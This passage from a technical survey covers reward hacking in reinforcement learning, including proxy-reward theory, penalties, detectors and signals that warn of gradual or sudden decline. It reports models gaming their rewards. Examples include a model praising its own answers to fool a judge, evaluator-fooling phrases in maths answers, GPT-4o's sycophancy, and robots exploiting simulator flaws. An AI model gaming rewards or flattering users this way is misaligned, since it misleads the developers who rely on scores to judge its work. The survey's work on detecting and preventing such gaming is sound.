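Away from the walls, the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction, which raises the true reward whenever the angle is under 90°. At the wall, $x$ can't increase further, but the policy can still raise the proxy by increasing $y$, which lowers the true reward. In larger problems the path meets many walls, and the true reward can start to fall at any of them.

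Along this path, the true reward changes direction abruptly but doesn't jump. It can jump when a different corner becomes the best one. In an example with two states and two actions, Karwowski and colleagues found that the optimal policy switches abruptly to another corner once the angle between the two rewards passes a critical value. They produced this switch by changing the proxy, not the size of the agent. A larger network might have a similar effect if it can represent corners that a smaller one can't, but their experiments don't test that.

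They also derive a rule for stopping early. If the angle is at most $\theta$, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the example this threshold is about 1.79. The proxy rises by 2.24 per unit before the wall and by 1 afterward, so training stops at the wall, where the true reward peaks.

The rule stops optimization early because it has to work for every true reward within that angle. If the true reward were $0.4x + 2.2y$, the angle would be the same, but the true reward would keep rising from 1.5 at the wall to 4.8 at the corner. Stopping early would then lose more than two-thirds of the possible gain.

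Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small grid, tree and random environments with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. This count includes very small drops, which were more common than large ones. Random rewards also may not resemble those that designers choose. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, and it requires developers to know a limit on the angle in advance.

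### Keeping the agent near familiar behavior

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different remedy that relies on the proxy's correlation with the true reward under their base policy. On the highway, this correlation is positive because the base policy imitates human drivers, whereas Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in runs of their own trained agents. Human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so their driving doesn't test what the proxy rewards in that situation.

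Their method penalizes the agent for visiting situations that the base policy rarely visits. The agent maximizes

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy, $\mu$ is the occupancy measure, $\sigma$ is the spread of proxy rewards under the base policy and $r$ is the correlation. The $\chi^2$ divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when the agent spends time in situations that are very rare under the base policy. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

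The usual KL penalty compares the agent's actions with the base policy's at each step, and small differences can add up over many steps. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous move at 1% of steps and the base policy at 0.1%. The KL divergence is only 0.014 nats per step, but over 200 steps the chance of at least one such move rises from 18% to 87%. In the glucose simulator, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

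The table shows the true reward in three environments that Pan and colleagues studied. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the rewards in the glucose task, so patient health is the true reward and saving money is the proxy. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
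| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. These figures are for the best penalty strength tried, which a developer who can't measure the true reward would struggle to find.

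In the two-strategy example, a penalty of 1 on blocking would make the agent switch at a skill of 0.9 instead of 0.8, and a penalty of more than 2 would prevent the switch. A penalty that stops today's agent from switching may therefore be too weak for a more capable one.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train an agent to perform as well as possible under the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their method optimizes worst-case performance, and on that measure their agents did better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues across several environments.

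Developers can also correct the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) compares the trained agent's behavior with a reference policy's and learns a correction that mainly lowers the score of overrated actions. On benchmarks from Pan and colleagues, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A simulated judge made the comparisons, so the results don't show how well the method works with inconsistent human judgments.

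### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues argue that extrapolating from smaller agents isn't enough, because those agents give little warning of a transition. They built a task called Polynomaly, in which a detector must pick out harmful policies without seeing the true reward. The detector also receives a *trusted policy*, a small or medium-sized one with acceptable behavior. One of the researchers labeled policies as acceptable or problematic based on their true reward. Ambiguous policies were left out, which probably makes the task easier than real monitoring.

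The detectors run the unknown policy and regularly compare its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same situation. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero for identical distributions, and take the mean or range over the run. The last three columns show AUROC, the pairwise ranking measure that Abahana also used. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

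| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured in one area | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed for commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

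Scores ranged from 45.2%, slightly worse than guessing, to 88.9%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and no detector was best on every task. The samples were small. The top score came from ranking 24 of 27 pairs correctly in a task with only three acceptable policies.

Pan and colleagues also report the best F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. On the first task, all three detectors scored 0.824. A detector that flagged every policy would get the same score, because seven of the ten policies are problematic.

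The results may be uneven partly because a policy can act differently from the trusted one without causing harm. A larger policy, for example, can differ because it drives better. The glucose example shows the opposite error, in which similar actions lead to very different outcomes. Polynomaly tests finished policies, so it doesn't measure lead time. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) extends automated detection to training episodes in 15 environments.

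### Later results from control and robotics

Control agents can change strategy abruptly during training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Its performance stayed nearly flat for long periods and improved fairly rapidly between them.

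The reward in this experiment was correct, so each switch made the policy better. Elliott and colleagues explain the switches with a theory in which an idealized learner prefers a simple policy until it has enough experience to favor a more complex one that earns more reward. If the reward were flawed and the best exploit were complex, the same theory would predict a sudden switch to the exploit. They don't test this prediction, and they leave open how closely ordinary training matches the idealized learner.

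The environment itself can also contain a threshold. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot gets a large false bonus for hard contact with the ground, but only when it moves faster than a set speed, so a slower agent would never encounter the bonus. An agent trained with the bonus earned less true reward than one trained without it.

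Harm can also grow while the agent gets better at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the robot's work. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed because the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, the latter within the margin of error. On a physical robot, Robometer training raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

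In a related set of runs, Luo and colleagues saw both changes from the first checkpoint they evaluated, so this was not a late switch. Most of the policy's early failures made little progress and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored much higher. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer openings.

In a second task, the policy has to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy nearby. This is closer to the two-strategy example because stacking the decoy directly replaces stacking the target. Luo and colleagues used the initial policy's scores to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised decoy stacking from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase it in the other two. These results compare only the start and end of training, so they don't show how abrupt the change was.

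Agents can exploit flawed simulators in a similar way. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy learned to make a box teleport into its grasp in a learned simulator by moving its hand into a lifting pose. The researchers ran the policy on the real robot and used the results to correct the simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such exploits are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, but the proof doesn't establish how suddenly an agent will find one.

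Neither Elliott and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues varied the size of the agent, so their results can't confirm or contradict the four transitions that Pan and colleagues found. Studies of language models that write code do compare capability levels. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold in one environment, where visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed some grasp of how to exploit the evaluator when questioned directly. In *SpecBench* (2026), by contrast, nearly all the models did well on the visible tests but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests, so the gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models. Greater capability can therefore reduce the harm from a flawed reward when it mainly helps a model do the real task.

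## Which signals warn of a gradual decline?

Developers have hundreds of steps in which to notice a gradual decline, but they can easily miss it because no single step looks wrong. If they compare each checkpoint with the one before, their baseline gets worse as the model does. An independent judge may also miss the same problems that the reward misses.

### Comparing with a fixed checkpoint

Suppose a developer regularly scores a model from 0 to 10 on the same 100 prompts, and an alarm sounds when the average falls by at least 0.4 points. The model starts at 7.0 and loses 0.1 points per check.

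| Check | Score | Fall since the previous check | Fall below the average of the previous five | Fall since check 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.1 | | 0.1 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 0.1 | | 0.4 (alarm) |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The model loses two points while passing every step-to-step test. Comparing the score with a rolling average doesn't reveal the decline either, because the average falls as fast as the score. Only the comparison with a fixed checkpoint detects it.

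Real scores are noisy. If the change on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average change over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.2, so the 0.4 limit is two standard errors. The step-to-step test would raise an alarm at about 7% of checks in the declining run and 2% in a run that isn't changing, too small a difference to be useful. The fixed comparison would have a 50% chance of raising an alarm at check 4 and a 98% chance at check 8.

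Developers can detect a gradual decline more easily if they use the same prompts at every check. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends comparing results item by item because differences between matched results are less uncertain. If the prompts' scores at two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, a developer who used new prompts at each check would need twice as many to measure the change as precisely.

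The simplest way to check for decline is to compare the trained model with the starting model. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, a large judge model that played no part in training scores both models' answers to the same query together, each from 0 to 10, so unusual strictness on one query affects both scores. But this comparison can reveal a decline very late. If quality rises from 6 to 7 before it declines, the model has to lose the whole gain before it scores below its starting point.

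The best checkpoint so far is therefore a useful second reference, though luck has probably inflated its score. Among 30 equally good checkpoints, each measured with a standard error of 0.2 points, the highest score will be about 0.4 points too high on average. The developer should score that checkpoint again on newly sampled answers before relying on it.

Wang and colleagues planted biases in an LLM judge and tested whether monitors could detect the resulting shortcut takeovers. Monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six, even when they were given the proxy scores. An LLM agent that compared early and late outputs found all six and dated them to within 20 steps of the reference onset on average. The agent searched the training logs after the fact, so these results don't establish how early it would have raised an alarm.

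### The gap between the proxy and an independent score

The most direct signal is a second score that isn't used in training. Its main drawback is cost. For this score, Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much per token as the one that supplied the reward, so they ran it only every 20 steps.

The clearest warning of a gradual decline is an independent score, such as a stronger judge's, that falls below its earlier peak while the proxy score keeps rising. The fall can be hard to see from one check to the next. In the main medical run, the stronger judge's score fell by only about a quarter of a point per check. The size of the gap between the two scores is a less reliable signal, because a judge that is always ten points stricter creates a gap without any hacking. In medical runs with the smallest model, the late gap was 50.0 points with the full rubric and 52.5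 with half the criteria removed, but the stronger judge's score was 16.3 in both. A widening gap doesn't prove a decline either, because quality may still be improving, only more slowly than the proxy score.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three leading models from different developers. Every 25 training steps, the panel graded answers to the same 300 medical prompts and 300 science prompts. The team then identified the rubric criteria that the training judge accepted at that check but not at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

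With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

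The medical rate was already 39% at the start, when the policy trained with the weaker judge was still improving, so the trend is more informative than the level. Part of the rise may also be noise, because once a policy stops improving, more of the newly credited criteria will be borderline ones that the judge accepts at one check and rejects at the next.

Running three expensive judges at every check is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*:

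1. The policy sees the rubric along with each prompt and writes ten answers.
2. The developer calculates how probable those answers are under the same policy, with and without the rubric in view.
3. The gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it.

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end every time, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look because both curves rise early in training, and a difference of 100 steps means the two peaks could be up to four checks apart.

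Both signals depend on the rubric, so neither can detect a flaw that the rubric leaves out. Even when the stronger judge was used for training, the panel preferred the trained model's answers when it graded with the rubric but preferred the original model's answers when it judged without one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. An independent judge should therefore assess some answers without the rubric.

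### When judge and human scores stop agreeing

Developers can also track how closely the proxy's scores match people's. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, trained language models to summarize posts and recorded ten checkpoints. The correlation between a GPT-4 judge and human raters fell from 0.84 to 0.61. They flag a decline when the drop exceeds its average during early calibration by two standard deviations, which happened at checkpoint 4.

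The correlation can fall even when the judge is as accurate as before. Suppose the judge's errors always have a standard deviation of 1 point. If real quality has a standard deviation of 1.55 points, the correlation is 0.84. If the outputs become more alike and the standard deviation of their quality halves, the correlation drops to 0.61. The correlation can also stay the same when quality falls, as it would if every answer got one point worse and the judge's scores didn't change. A developer should therefore look at the average human rating as well.

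Measuring this correlation with human ratings also requires new ratings at every checkpoint, although Akter and colleagues write that their system needs no further human labels after calibration.

### Metrics from a different family

A second preference model may share the reward's biases and so miss the decline. When researchers trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the images became badly oversaturated while three other preference and aesthetic scores rose. It is safer to measure something the reward was not designed to assess. For images, this could be variety among pictures made from one prompt, artifacts (which ArtifactReward measures) or fine detail.

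The average difference between neighboring pixels is a crude measure of detail. It takes almost no compute and falls when textured backgrounds turn into flat color. But grainy noise raises it, so a generator that replaces texture with noise could appear unchanged.

Measuring variety takes more computation because it requires many images per prompt. Some variety is normally lost as the reward rises, so a developer can compare a run with an earlier one at the same reward instead of at the same training step. *iADD* (2026) similarly compares different training methods at the same reward.

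For text, simple counts can reveal a great deal. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tracked several during training:

| Task | Statistic | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | Share formatted as lists | To about 50%, against 8% in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Length | Doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Longest passage shared with the post | Doubled |
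| News summaries, trained for factual accuracy | Share of tokens that are numbers | Fell rapidly |

In the last result, the score rose for the wrong reason, since a summary with no figures avoids numerical errors but also tells the reader less. These counts can't establish harm, because some questions are best answered with a list, and the counts only cover habits that someone thought to track. They are most useful for deciding which outputs to read.

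General benchmarks can be misleading. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares answers, Wang and colleagues' model that learned to praise its own answers scored 10.5, up from 10.3 before training. The model trained without a planted bias scored only 8.5, although it was much better at following instructions. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's LLM judge also rewarded the self-praising model's habits. A writing benchmark ranked the two models correctly, with 3.9 for the self-praising model and 4.4 for the other.

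### KL divergence

KL divergence takes little extra computation because training usually computes the probabilities it needs. It measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether the policy has improved. If a summarizer that was equally likely to write either of two summaries now writes one of them 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats whether that summary is the better or the worse one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Wang and colleagues, makes the same criticism and notes that overoptimization happens even under strict KL limits.

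A KL penalty has the same weakness, as He and colleagues point out. If the starting generator is equally likely to produce two images, the best penalized policy favors the one with the higher proxy score. With $\beta = 0.1$, a worse image that scores 0.1 higher becomes 2.7 times as likely as the better one.

KL is more useful as a budget. If a developer has found the KL at which one run peaked, a second run with the same reward model and algorithm will probably peak at a similar KL. Gao and colleagues found that this held for two sizes of policy. The budget doesn't apply to a new reward model, and it doesn't protect against a policy that exploits rare, enormous errors while its KL stays close to zero. The χ² divergence is more sensitive to these rare errors. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robot control, cites a proof that penalizing χ² divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty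 can't.

### Disagreement among reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, they should give different scores to an output that exploits only one of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tested three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The examples below use a multiple of 0.5.

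| Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 (one is fooled) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 (all are fooled) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The average can't tell the first two cases apart, but the other two rules can. None of them gives any warning in the third.

Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization under best-of-n with the two cautious rules, even after mislabeling a quarter of the comparisons. Preventing it in reinforcement learning also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

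Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using preference data from people instead of from a larger model. They pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 outputs, they chose differently more than half the time. The reward models' rankings also diverged further as a policy trained, so rising disagreement is a sign that the policy's outputs are becoming less like the data the reward models were trained on.

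Ensembles whose members had different pretraining selected the best summaries, which beat the starting model's 90% of the time, against 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. But the overuse of lists, the longer summaries and the missing numbers appeared with ensembles too, because every member rewarded them. Far from their training data, all the members can make the same mistake with confidence. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

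A newer paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), supports this. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on grade-school mathematics by asking evaluator models whether each answer was correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then dropped sharply in longer training while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write lines such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators smoothed the reward curve but didn't prevent the collapse. They didn't test a rule that penalizes disagreement among evaluators, but they report that most evaluators endorsed the bad reasoning, so such a rule might not have helped much.

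An ensemble of five full reward models takes about five times as much compute to run as one. A developer who only wants a warning can run it on a sample of outputs. *UMM-RM* (2025) also describes designs that need less compute, whose members share one large network and differ only in small added parts. Sharing more of the network presumably makes shared mistakes more likely.

### Sharpness of the reward around an image

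If an invisible change to an image would greatly lower its score, the score probably rests on something a viewer can't see. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measure this as the largest drop in reward that a small change to the pixels can cause:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $x$ a generated image, $\epsilon$ a change to its pixels and $\rho$ the largest change allowed. Moving the pixels once, by a distance $\rho$, in the direction that lowers the reward fastest gives an estimate of the minimum. This requires only one gradient calculation and one extra scoring per image, with no second judge. However, the reward must have a usable gradient, which rules out many checkers.

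Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and recorded the reward's sharpness during training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so images tended to score worse on both as the reward became sharper. These two models stand in for human preference, and no people rated the images. Both can share HPSv2's preferences, as the FLUX.1-dev run showed. Any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions during training will also be strongly correlated, even if one doesn't help predict the other. Kim and Sim don't report how early sharpness could warn of a decline.

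Some slow failures leave sharpness unchanged. When Eyring and colleagues rewarded images for redness, adding a little red raised the score by the same amount in any image, so sharpness stayed constant while the pictures turned red. Sharpness is therefore better at detecting subtle pixel patterns than broad shifts in color or composition.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter and colleagues' *Evaluator Stress Test* checks whether a high score depends on an answer's form or its content. It rewrites each answer in two ways and has the judge score the results:

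- **Five versions with a different form.** These might turn paragraphs into bullet points or remove headings, while keeping the meaning and roughly the same length.
- **Five versions with different content.** These paraphrase the answer or extract its key information, while keeping the layout.

If $\Delta_{\text{form}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ are the average drops in score, the test statistic is approximately

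$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{form}}}{\Delta_{\text{form}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

and the test flags the answer if $G$ exceeds 0.6. Suppose an answer scores 8.0, its reformatted versions average 7.4 and its reworded versions average 7.8. The drops are 0.6 and 0.2, so $G$ is 0.75 and the test flags the answer. Automatic checks reject rewrites that stray too far from the original.

One weakness of $G$ is that even a slight preference for tidy formatting can push a good judge above the threshold. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a good judge should score it about the same as the original, which leaves $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ close to zero. $G$ can also leave its intended range of 0 to 1 if a paraphrase scores higher than the original.

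For control agents, the equivalent of form is anything the agent might exploit, such as the simulator's physics settings. Akter and colleagues report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall across 15 control environments. At the rate of hacking they observed, 213 in 1,000 episodes, this would mean 174 caught, 39 missed and 48 false alarms. These figures are not good evidence for the stress test, because the same team had already reported them in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* for a set of six detectors, before it introduced the test. None of the six, as described, works by perturbing anything.

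For language models, a system that combines the stress test with correlation tracking and a check for invalid reasoning has headline figures of 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall. These match the best result among eight combinations of task and judge. The averages over all eight are about 72% precision and 76% recall. The next table compares the system with other signals by F1 score.

| Signal | F1 |
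|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.534 |
| KL-based method | 0.652 |
| Disagreement among reward models | 0.687 |
| Correlation tracking without the stress test | 0.694 |
| Full system | 0.734 |

The stress test adds only modestly to overall detection because it mainly catches cases that rely on formatting. Alone, it caught 76% of those cases, but only 12% of sycophantic agreement, 14% of confident falsehoods and 18% of invented citations. Correlation tracking, with the help of human ratings, caught 67% to 71% of each of the last three types.

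The full system raised an alarm a median of three checkpoints before the onset of decline, defined as the point at which people prefer the model's outputs less than half the time. The middle half of cases fell between two and four checkpoints, which is a long lead time in runs of ten. But a model that people once preferred 65% of the time has already lost much of its advantage by the onset, so some of these alarms may have come after quality began to fall. The system added 2.1% to training time, not counting the work of human raters.

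Gradual failures are common enough to make this worthwhile. In the control experiments, 67% of hacking cases emerged gradually, 24% suddenly and 9% intermittently.

### Human spot checks

People can notice problems that no metric measures, but this helps only if developers act on those observations. The best-documented production case is OpenAI's release of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

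The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

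OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. The measures in such trials include thumbs-up ratings, so they may have missed the same problems as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

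The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavioral problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and an early trial for users who want to give feedback.

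OpenAI hasn't published quality scores from the training run, so we can't tell whether the sycophancy built up gradually, though the change was sudden for users. The case is still relevant to slow declines because the only warning before launch was a vague impression, which is hard to weigh against favorable numbers.

Blind comparisons can make such impressions easier to act on. Testers see two answers to the same prompt, one from the new model and one from a fixed earlier version, and choose the better one without knowing which model wrote which. The test needs enough pairs to detect a decline. If people prefer the new model only 40% of the time, a test with 50 pairs could easily give any result from 26% to 54%. With 200 pairs, the range narrows to 33% to 47%, which is entirely below half. Testers may also prefer flattering answers, so it helps to ask which answer is more accurate or useful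 as well as which one they prefer.

### What to do after an alarm

The developer can first check whether the decline is real by sampling new answers from the current model and several saved checkpoints, then having an independent judge or human readers score them together. The scores also help estimate when quality peaked during training.

If the decline is real, the developer should stop and return to a checkpoint near the peak. A late alarm does less harm here than in a sudden collapse. If quality peaked at step 240 and the alarm sounds at step 360, the developer has wasted 120 training steps but can still recover the best model if they saved it.

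The estimate of the peak doesn't have to be exact. Under the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, stopping 20% before or after the peak distance keeps about 98% of the peak gain. So if one of their runs without a KL penalty peaked at step 500, almost any checkpoint between steps 400 and 600 would do. When two checkpoints' scores are too close to separate, the earlier one is usually safer because it has had less time to learn flaws that the judges may have missed.

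A developer who returns to an earlier checkpoint still needs to repair the reward. Rentschler and Roberts point out that early stopping avoids the collapse but leaves the underlying weakness in place, so further training on the same reward will probably lead to the same decline. In their experiments, showing the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of training prompts prevented most of the decline. Akter and colleagues responded to alarms during training by penalizing exploitative formatting, varying the judge or filtering the data, which raised the rate at which people preferred the model's answers from 52.1% to 60.4%. After such a repair, the developer can resume from the saved checkpoint and use it as the fixed reference for the next round of checks.

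## Which signals warn of a sudden change?

A signal warns of a sudden change only if it shifts early enough for developers to stop the run. Many monitors can distinguish a failed model from a healthy one, but only after the failure has begun. Counting how often a model uses a known shortcut can give early warning if developers sample enough outputs and check often. For most other signals, the evidence comes from a few runs or from settings other than reinforcement learning.

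### How to score a warning

PREWARN, the evaluation method from De Negri and colleagues, scores a monitor separately on classifying a finished response, detecting a failure that is under way, and warning of a failure before it begins. Polynomaly tests only classification, because its detectors evaluate finished control policies. The main PREWARN tests allow false alarms on at most 5% of healthy responses.

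The team applied PREWARN to repetition loops in three open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. As monitors they used *probes*, small linear classifiers applied to a model's internal activations at one layer as it generates each token. In one of these models, Apertus, probes at every layer separated looping responses from healthy ones with an AUROC above 0.96. But the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as much of the text just before a loop as the one at the worst layer. A developer who chose a probe by its AUROC could easily pick one that rarely gives a warning before a loop.

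Some alarms precede the onset by chance, so the table compares the probes with random alarms under the same 5% budget. The percentages cover only the looping responses that raised an alarm.

| Model | First alarm before the loop, probe | First alarm before the loop, random | Probe's median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
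| Mistral | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The probes beat chance on all three models but warned before most loops on only two. On prompts from sources excluded from training, the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. Response length may explain part of the result, because loops in Apertus and Llama usually begin after a healthy response would have ended.

When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. About 3.2% of the Apertus responses looped. In 1,000 responses, the probe would warn of about 21 of the 32 loops in advance, but it would also flag about 48 healthy responses.

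De Negri and colleagues cite a cautionary example from medicine. The Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. On predictions made before clinicians had recognized the illness, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model's predictions probably depended in part on the clinicians' suspicions.

Developers can apply the same rules to training runs by fixing the threshold in advance, timing alarms relative to the onset and comparing them with random alarms. PREWARN's case study doesn't test this, since it follows single responses from models that are no longer training. Runs are also much scarcer than responses, and with fewer than 20 healthy runs, a 5% false-alarm budget allows no false alarms. The budget also has to apply to the whole run rather than to each check. If each check has a 1% chance of a false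 alarm, a healthy run with 40 independent checks has a 33% chance of at least one.

### Counting rare shortcuts

Suppose a shortcut appears in 1% of outputs and lowers their quality from 7 to 2. The average falls by only 0.05 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise in a 100-prompt test. Examining individual outputs can still reveal the problem, as with Abahana's prompt-level comparisons. A developer who counts the shortcut directly has a 95% chance of finding at least one example in 300 outputs, but only a 39% chance in 50.

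Counting how often a model uses a shortcut requires a rule that recognizes the shortcut. For code, the rule might flag programs that define their own test function, or programs that pass the training checker but fail a stricter one. EleutherAI tracked the gap between an exploitable checker and a secure one during reinforcement learning. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the task, with bugs that the exploitable checker had missed.

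Such errors matter most while the shortcut is rare. If a rule wrongly flags 1% of normal outputs, a rise in the shortcut's true rate from 0.1% to 1% looks like a rise from 1.1% to 2%. In a sample of 300, the rule would flag about three outputs before the rise and six after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Reading the six outputs takes a few minutes and would usually show whether any of them is a real hack.

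Developers could also make the shortcut easier to find by adding *canaries*, test problems that are deliberately easy to hack. The growth model for shortcuts gives a rough estimate of the possible lead time. If the odds of hacking are ten times higher on canaries than on ordinary problems and grow at the same rate $k$, they reach any given level $\ln(10)/k$ steps earlier on canaries, or 46 steps earlier when $k = 0.05$. When 1.5% of ordinary outputs contain the shortcut, about 13% of canary outputs would. Doubling $k$ would halve the lead time.

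This calculation is untested, and EleutherAI lists the effectiveness of canaries as an open question. Its fine-tuning experiments suggest that their effectiveness depends on the model. The team trained GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, both found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen's rate was below 5%. A canary built around one exploit might therefore fail to show that a Qwen model had learned a different one.

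Canaries also have to stay out of the training data. If the policy trains on them, it earns reward for hacking them, which makes hacking take over faster.

### How often to check

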